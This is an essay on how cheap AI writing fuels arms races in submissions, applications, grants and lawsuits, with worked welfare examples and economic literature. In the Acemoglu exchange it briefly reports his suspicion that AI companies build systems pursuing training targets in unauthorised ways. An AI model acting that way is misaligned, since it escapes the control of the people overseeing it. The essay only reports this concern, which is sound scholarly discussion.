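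In October, submissions rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a 4.4% increase from September, compared with an average monthly increase of 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too short to establish a trend, but the limit didn't immediately reduce the total.

A limit per person can fail to reduce the total because most people are below it. If 9,900 researchers submit one paper a month each and another 100 submit 20 each, the total is 11,900. A limit of two per person cuts that to 10,100. But if AI then helps a fifth of the 9,900 write a second paper, the total rises to 12,080 without anyone breaking the rule.

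The arXiv limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research groups to have different co-authors submit their papers. A team of five could then submit ten papers a month.

The limit may still help arXiv's volunteer moderators, who check submissions before they appear. The head of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the limit stops those papers, moderators could have less work even as total submissions grow.

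The limit also affects people who use AI to do more good research. Rejected papers count towards it, and Avasthi (2026) complains that moderators' available time now determines how much science enters the record.

Limits on job applications can fail to stop escalation. Freelancer.com limits how many applications each member can send per month, but the number of applications per job still roughly doubled. A single employer can limit how many applications it accepts from each candidate, but candidates can still apply elsewhere.

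An employer could instead close a vacancy after the first 200 applications. This would limit the total, but it would also start a speed race like the one between trading firms, because software that applies within seconds of a job appearing would have an advantage.

### AI detectors and disclosure

Some rules restrict the use of AI itself. NIH doesn't consider an application original if AI "substantially developed" any section of it. Its policy allows AI help with "limited aspects" but doesn't define how much help counts as substantial development. NIH uses software to look for AI-written text, and if it finds such text after awarding a grant, it can withhold money or end the grant. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead researchers to certify that AI didn't substantially develop their application.

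Detectors can miss AI-written text or flag text that a person wrote, and a setting that reduces one error usually increases the other. For example, a detector might catch 80% of AI-written applications and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 applications are AI-written, it would flag 160 correctly and 8 wrongly. If only 20 are, it would flag 16 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than a third of the flagged applications would have been written by people.

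AI detectors' error rates vary widely. The detector that Shah and Levy used flagged almost none of the court complaints from before 2023, so it seems to rarely flag human writing by mistake, but this test doesn't measure how much AI-written text it misses. The results of the detector tried on complaints in Santa Clara depended heavily on its settings.

Applicants with access to a detector can have a language model rewrite their text until it passes. Readers then need a better detector, and applicants need better ways to get past it. Both sides spend money on this second arms race, which does not improve the applications.

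Disclosure rules depend on honesty, which can put people at a disadvantage. Suppose a researcher gains 10 units of benefit from using AI secretly and would lose 50 if caught. The researcher then gains on average by hiding it as long as the chance of getting caught is below 20%, and people who follow the rule lose out to those who don't.

A rule that doesn't penalise disclosure gives people less reason to lie. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the paper is good enough. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for people who submit AI "slop", Gault reports. But moderators still have to read a paper to decide whether it is slop, so the ban saves them work only if it deters people from submitting poor papers.

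### Proof that is still hard to fake

Readers can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily supply. In the earlier example of two people competing for one job, the employer could again tell who is stronger by using a supervised test that took as much effort as a tailored letter did before AI. But the strong applicant would then have to spend the 1 unit of effort that AI had saved her.

Tests and interviews restore employers' information about applicants by requiring applicants to put in effort again, sometimes more than before. Interviews also take up employers' time. Supervised tests and interviews are harder for people who can't easily take time off work or travel.

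People who give references risk their own reputations if they recommend poor candidates. arXiv used to let new authors submit papers if they had an academic email address. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, which favours newcomers with good contacts.

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has also required proof of peer review before posting review articles and position papers in computer science, according to Singh (2025). Journal and conference reviewers now do some of the work that arXiv's moderators would otherwise do, and papers that haven't been peer reviewed have to wait.

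A signal can also be informative because it is scarce. A job site could give each applicant two tokens a month to attach to applications for the jobs they want most. Applicants can't use AI to produce more tokens the way they can use it to produce more letters. If 300 people apply for a job and 12 of them use a token, the employer can start with those 12.

The site could also sell tokens, which would discourage people from using them carelessly but would favour applicants with more money. In either case, tokens reduce total effort only if people stop sending applications without them. Otherwise, employers may save reading time while applicants send as many letters as ever.

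### Lotteries among qualified applicants

If a funder chooses at random among proposals that meet a standard, applicants gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond it. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) gives several examples of selection by lottery. The British Academy uses a lottery for one class of grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may use one to break ties at the funding cutoff. The University of Amsterdam is choosing its 2026–27 medical students by lottery.

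Funders have good reason to look for alternatives. Valvassori Bolgè reports that applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose by 60% in a year.

A lottery can save a lot of effort if the number of applicants stays the same. Under the contest formula, ten equal rivals for a grant worth 100 each put in effort worth 9, for a total of 90. If a qualifying proposal takes effort worth only 4 and a lottery picks the winner, the total falls to 40. Each applicant then has a 10% chance of winning 100, so the expected gain is 6 after subtracting effort.

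The gain from a lottery attracts more applicants. If anyone can apply, researchers keep entering until there are 25, each putting in 4 units of effort for a 4% chance of funding, and their total effort reaches 100. If AI then cuts the effort for a qualifying proposal to 0.4, 250 people apply. Total effort is still 100, but the funder now has 250 proposals to check. A lottery therefore saves effort only if entry is limited.

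Valvassori Bolgè proves that if judges can measure effort accurately, a lottery among applicants above a threshold produces the most total effort, because people who would have stayed out of a strict ranking take part. When measurement is less accurate, giving the prizes to the best performers produces more effort.

This may help a university that wants more students to prepare well, but not a funder that wants researchers to spend less time on applications. The theory doesn't show which effect is larger in actual lotteries.

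A lottery is fairer to newcomers than a ranking that rewards famous names, provided newcomers can reach the threshold. But it gives the best proposal no better chance than one that barely qualifies, which matters less if reviewers couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

### Limits on lawsuits

Judges have mostly responded to AI-written filings by punishing mistakes. *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*, by Baker Donelson, a law firm that advises employers, lists fines of $500 to $10,000 for filings with invented citations. One plaintiff had to pay $1,500 for a 112-page brief full of fictitious cases.

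Such fines are probably too small and too rare to reduce the number of lawsuits. If one in 20 people who sue with AI had to pay $1,500, the average cost of suing would rise by $75, far less than the $4,500 that AI saved each plaintiff in the earlier employment example. The fines also apply only to invented citations, which should become rarer as models improve, so people could avoid the fines without filing less.

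Making the losing side pay both sides' legal costs would be a much stronger deterrent, but it would stop good claims as well as bad ones. In the same example, one employee had a 5% chance of winning $50,000 and another had an 80% chance of winning $5,000 in unpaid wages. Each would spend $500 on the case and the employer $20,000. Under this rule, the first employee would lose $16,975 on average by suing. The second would lose $100 on average, even though the claim would probably succeed.

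Judges can make a party pay for the unnecessary work it caused. This does not penalize honest claims, but the judge has to work out which filings were unnecessary, and a plaintiff without savings may never pay.

Courts can also relieve a party of the need to answer the other side's extra filings. In *Thomas v. Delaware Technical and Community College*, a self-represented plaintiff had made more than 49 filings and used AI without properly checking its output. In November 2025, the court told the employer that it didn't need to answer further filings unless ordered to.

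That order saves the employer money and leaves the plaintiff free to file. It also removes any advantage the plaintiff could have gained by running up the employer's costs. It reduces the court's work much less, because the judge still has to look at each new filing to decide whether it needs an answer.

Rules about AI can also create new disputes. In *Rako v. VMware*, a California court banned filings with citations that AI had invented. The two sides then began using accusations about AI against each other, and the court required them to try to settle such disputes between themselves before bringing them to the court.

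Judges can limit the total more directly by capping pages or setting a timetable. As with discovery, such limits preserve the savings from AI only if judges don't relax them when the work gets cheaper. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face a flood of filings to take longer over their decisions or leave more of the work to assistants.

Older restrictions on who may give legal advice can hold back one side of a dispute. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the claims are weak. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but it uses legal terms such as "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay.

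The non-profit organisation Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form for replying to a debt collector's lawsuit, and won a court order protecting the volunteers from New York's ban on legal advice by non-lawyers. The state appealed, and a higher court overturned the order. It is unclear whether such bans also cover chatbots. If they do, collectors could use AI to sue in bulk, while the people they sue would struggle to get AI help with their replies.

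## Adding up the welfare effects across the economy

A tool can increase welfare even if it doubles what both sides spend, and a limit on lawsuits can reduce welfare if it stops worthwhile ones. A fair assessment of any of these markets should therefore count five things: the resources both sides spend, the burden on third parties, changes in the accuracy of decisions, transfers, and access for people who used to be priced out. To avoid double counting, accuracy covers only the cases people would have brought anyway, and access covers the new ones.

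In this invented example, a city tribunal can order landlords to mend a tenant's heating and pay the tenant $300 in compensation. A repair costs $500. It is worth $1,500 to a tenant who needs it, for a net gain of $1,000, but only $100 to a tenant with a weak claim, for a net loss of $400.

Before AI, tenants bring 100 claims a year, and each side spends $200 per claim. With AI, each side spends $75 per claim, but tenants bring 400 claims. The tribunal still spends $100 on each claim. Polished statements make claims harder to judge, so the tribunal wrongly refuses ten more repairs among the 100 original claims. Among the 300 new claims, it orders 120 repairs that tenants need and 50 that they don't.

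| Entry | Before AI | With AI | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources spent by both sides | $40,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 |
| Third-party load | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$30,000 |
| Accuracy | | 10 more needed repairs refused | −$10,000 |
| Access | | 120 needed and 50 unneeded repairs | +$100,000 |
| Transfers | | Landlords pay tenants $48,000 more in compensation | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **+$40,000** |

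Spending by the parties and the tribunal doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, yet the city is $40,000 better off.

In a second version of the example, only the access entry changes. The tribunal still grants 170 of the new claims, but tenants needed just 50 of those repairs. The gain from access drops to $2,000, and the city ends up $58,000 worse off. The number of claims, the spending and the success rates are the same in both versions, so those measures would not reveal the difference.

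Transfers add up to zero, but they matter for fairness. If a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to a tenant as to a landlord, the $48,000 in compensation adds $24,000 to the total, which isn't enough to reverse the second verdict.

Nobody has estimated all the quantities in this table for a real market. For example, researchers have simulated how less informative letters affect hiring on Freelancer.com and counted the extra filings in federal courts, but nobody has measured what those filings cost defendants.

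### What GDP includes

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces for final use, and it can rise when two sides buy tools whose effects cancel out. Suppose a hospital and an insurer each spend $10 million on American software to use for several years. Statisticians treat this as investment, so US GDP rises by $20 million even if the insurer pays the same claims as before.

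If the two businesses rent the software by the month instead, statisticians treat the fees as a business cost. The software company then adds more to GDP and its two customers add less, so the total stays the same unless the customers raise their prices. But when a divorcing couple each pay for legal help, both bills count as household consumption and add to GDP.

GDP also leaves out most of what ordinary people put into a contest, such as the evening a tenant spends on a claim or the hours applicants spend in AI interviews. But if the tribunal hires another clerk to cope with the claims, GDP goes up, because statisticians value most government services at what they cost. GDP could therefore rise in both versions of the city.

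Economists have long known about this problem. In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), William Nordhaus and James Tobin built an alternative measure of welfare that left out "regrettables" such as police and defence, which people pay for only to prevent something worse.

Current figures on AI can't separate its use in contests from other uses. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that investment in data centres has climbed sharply while the effect on overall productivity still looks small. An arms race could produce that pattern, but so could any new technology that most firms hardly use yet, which is how Carollo and colleagues describe AI in mid-2026.

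### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known attempt to subtract harmful AI work from the total is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024). Acemoglu first estimated the gains before subtracting any harm. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of American labour tasks, that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, which he lowered to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

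Those figures leave out new kinds of work. Some of it could be harmful, such as misleading advertisements or automated computer attacks. To estimate the harm, Acemoglu used a 2023 study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues, which found that people would pay to use Instagram or TikTok as long as others did, but would rather nobody used them. He estimated that each user brings in $53 of revenue a month and loses $19 in welfare.

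Acemoglu applied this ratio to a group of activities that included arms races in computer security. If AI expanded these activities enough to add 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 0.72%. He called the attempt "very speculative".

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out that Acemoglu gives no empirical reason to expect most new AI products to be harmful, and that people use the image generator Midjourney because it is fun, not because their friends have trapped them into it. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* adds that the harms of AI may not resemble those of social media, and that the calculation leaves out good new tasks.

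They are right that the 0.72% has little evidence behind it, but the Midjourney example doesn't apply to contests. Someone who makes pictures for fun has no rival, whereas a job applicant who refuses to use AI may lose out to one who uses it. The size of the harm in contests is unknown, because nobody has measured the equivalent of the $53 and $19 for lawsuits, appeals or applications.

The ordinary gains are uncertain too. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that in 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different assumptions and reached a very different forecast. If firms could profitably use AI for 80% of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, Acemoglu's 0.66% would become 2.3%. His inputs came from experiments with early tools, and he left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years.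 Both choices look dated at the end of 2026.

In June 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that he still doubted big gains from automation would come easily. In October he posted questions about AI online, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints both sides. Acemoglu agreed that AI could be "very important and transformative" and argued that democratic institutions should decide its direction. He also suspected that AI companies were building "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue their training targets in ways nobody authorised.

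Gans replied that Acemoglu's remedy of confining AI to safe areas would have prevented most of the uses people now value. In the heating example, this restriction would stop the 300 new claims without anyone finding out how many were good.

The same month, Acemoglu told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that anything close to superintelligence would end the labour market, and that this threat could arise within ten years, according to РИА Новости's *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026). The wording may be off, because this is a Russian state agency's summary of a German interview. The warning also concerns a far more capable technology than the one behind the 0.66% figure.

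### Where people work after automation

Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued in *The Zero-Sum Economy* (2018) that automation moves people into zero-sum contests. Factories may need fewer workers as machines improve, but there is no natural limit to how many lawyers, traders, campaign staff or security experts two rivals can use against each other.

Suppose 80 out of 100 workers make goods and 20 work in contests. Machines then let 40 workers make the same goods, and the other 40 join the contests. Everyone still has a job and the factories are twice as productive, but there are no more goods than before. This could help explain why impressive technology sometimes coincides with slow growth.

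Turner gave examples of such work but did not measure how many people do it. Many of the jobs also do some good, since lawyers settle disputes and police deter crime. Workers who leave factories can also become nurses or teachers instead.

Research on talent offers some support for the worry. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny compared countries' growth rates with what their students studied. Countries where the share of students in engineering was ten percentage points higher grew about half a percentage point faster per year. Countries with more law students grew more slowly, but that link could be chance. Fast growth may also draw people into engineering, so the comparison can't establish cause and effect.

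In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017), Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl collected estimates of how much each profession helps or harms everyone else, and stressed that these were very uncertain. In these estimates, high-paid professions tended to harm others, while low-paid ones tended to benefit them.

Adding up the value of the prizes would overstate the waste. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, notes that firms spend far less on seeking political favours than the favours are worth. Adding up the spending instead requires researchers to assume what each payment was for.

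Language models complicate Turner's argument because they can do contest work as well as factory work. If software drafts the appeals, a hospital may need fewer people to argue with insurers, and some of the staff it no longer needs for this could do more useful work. Whether that happens depends on how much the number of appeals grows.

### Defence that moves the harm elsewhere

The contests so far mostly set two sides against each other, but a defender can also harm other defenders. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and the defender's tools less effective. This second effect matters more when the defender has spent more, because there is more defence to undermine. Buying protection can therefore give the attacker a reason to invest.

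Under Bono's main assumptions, both sides in the arms race eventually settle at a steady level of spending, no matter how much each spends at first, though that level can be high.

Bono then goes beyond the formal model and considers an attacker who can choose among many targets. Suppose the attacker will do damage of 100 to one of two similar firms, so each expects to lose 50. If one firm spends 20 on protection, the attacker turns to the other, whose expected loss rises to 100. The second firm then spends 20 as well, which brings its expected loss back to 50. Together the firms have spent 40 and still expect total damage of 100. In practice the protection would also stop some attacks, but each firm buys it partly to divert attackers to the other.

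Firms have the opposite incentive with information about attacks. Suppose a shared warning system costs 30 and saves each of ten firms 20. Together they would gain 170, but no firm would pay 30 by itself to save 20. Bono therefore expects firms to buy too much private protection and too little shared information.

Bono presents this as an economic argument, not a proved result. The half about private protection also depends on where the harm goes. If an attack spreads from each victim to its business partners, protecting one firm protects the others, and Bono cites earlier research finding that firms then spend too little on protection.

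Similarly, an insurer that checks bills more aggressively could push doubtful billing towards other insurers, although nobody has shown that it does. A system that shows doctors the insurer's rules in advance, like the one Optum tested, is closer to the shared warning.

### What contests produce

Contests can also produce benefits that don't appear in dispute records. In the heating example, some landlords may repair the heating promptly because they know tenants can now easily complain, and those tenants would never file a claim. If 100 more landlords made needed repairs promptly, the city would gain $100,000, turning the $58,000 loss into a $42,000 gain. Weak claims could have the opposite effect if landlords raised rents to cover the cost of disputes.

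Contests can also make the contestants better at something useful. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), a model of educational competition in Korea, separates learning that makes children more capable from effort that only improves their rank. If every family gave up the ranking effort, the same children could get the same places, so a planner would cut it to zero. Cutting the learning would harm every child. But an hour of mathematics practice may involve both, which makes it hard for a real government to reduce the ranking effort without also reducing the learning.

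Advertising has the same mixture, and economists have argued for decades about whether it is wasteful. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) found that Americans paid about 25% more for glasses in states that banned eyeglass advertising than in states that did not restrict it. The advertising helped people find cheaper opticians. But if two well-known cola makers each spend $100 million to win customers from the other and end up with the same sales as before, buyers have learned very little from the ads.

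Not all of the $200 million is waste, either. Payments to a television channel or a search engine are transfers, which help fund programmes and services that people use for free. The costs to society are the work of making and placing the adverts, the time people spend looking at them, and any purchases they regret. Advertising is most likely to be wasteful when buyers already know the products, and AI that produces a thousand versions of a familiar advert would probably add to the waste.

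### When cheaper AI saves resources

Very cheap AI might reduce the total cost of even a pointless contest to very little, but only if people don't respond by producing proportionally more documents. In the basic contest formula, when the cost per document falls tenfold, people produce exactly ten times as many, so the total cost stays the same.

In the dispute over 100, each side spends 25 whatever a page costs, as long as extra pages make a difference. Suppose nobody reads past page 500. At 0.05 per page, each side spends its 25 on 500 pages, and at lower prices neither has a reason to write more. At 0.01 per page, each spends 5, so the lower price saves each side 20. The sides may then spend the savings on something else that helps them win, such as an expert witness or a stronger model.

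Human time also limits the savings from AI. Suppose a document takes $90 of drafting, $10 of checking by the sender and $30 of the recipient's time. If AI cuts the drafting to $1, the total cost per document falls from $130 to $41, and the saving disappears once there are about 3.2 times as many documents. Free drafting would raise that limit only to 3.25 times. If AI also cut the recipient's cost to $3, the number of documents could grow about ninefold before the saving disappeared, but the recipient might make worse decisions.

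The limited evidence is mixed. On Freelancer.com, each application took less time after ChatGPT came out, but the total time applicants spent per job went up. In legal discovery, software greatly reduced the hours of review, but nobody knows whether total costs fell.

More output isn't always wasteful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) asks why Americans still work long hours when output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007. In its simplified model, firms share a fixed amount of revenue, and each uses higher productivity to produce more, even though under certain conditions all firms and workers would be better off if none did. This result leaves out customers, who benefit from getting more goods for the same money, whereas extra pages in an insurance dispute have no customers who benefit in this way.

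The price of AI also differs from the cost of the resources it uses. If the two sides together pay 50 for software that costs 10 to supply, the other 40 is a transfer to the supplier. Replacing people with software could therefore reduce waste even if the two sides spend as much as before. AI companies may use up part of that gain by spending heavily to win such profits. Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre boom has already pushed up the prices of inputs that other industries also need, such as memory chips.

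For the saved labour to benefit the economy, the people the software replaces must also find other useful work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each ignore most of the demand they destroy when they lay off workers. Suppose one of ten firms saves 5 by automating, while the lost wages reduce sales across the market by 20. The firm bears only 2 of that loss, so it gains 3. If all ten automate, each loses 20 in sales and ends up 15 worse off. The loss should be smaller if the workers soon earn as much elsewhere.
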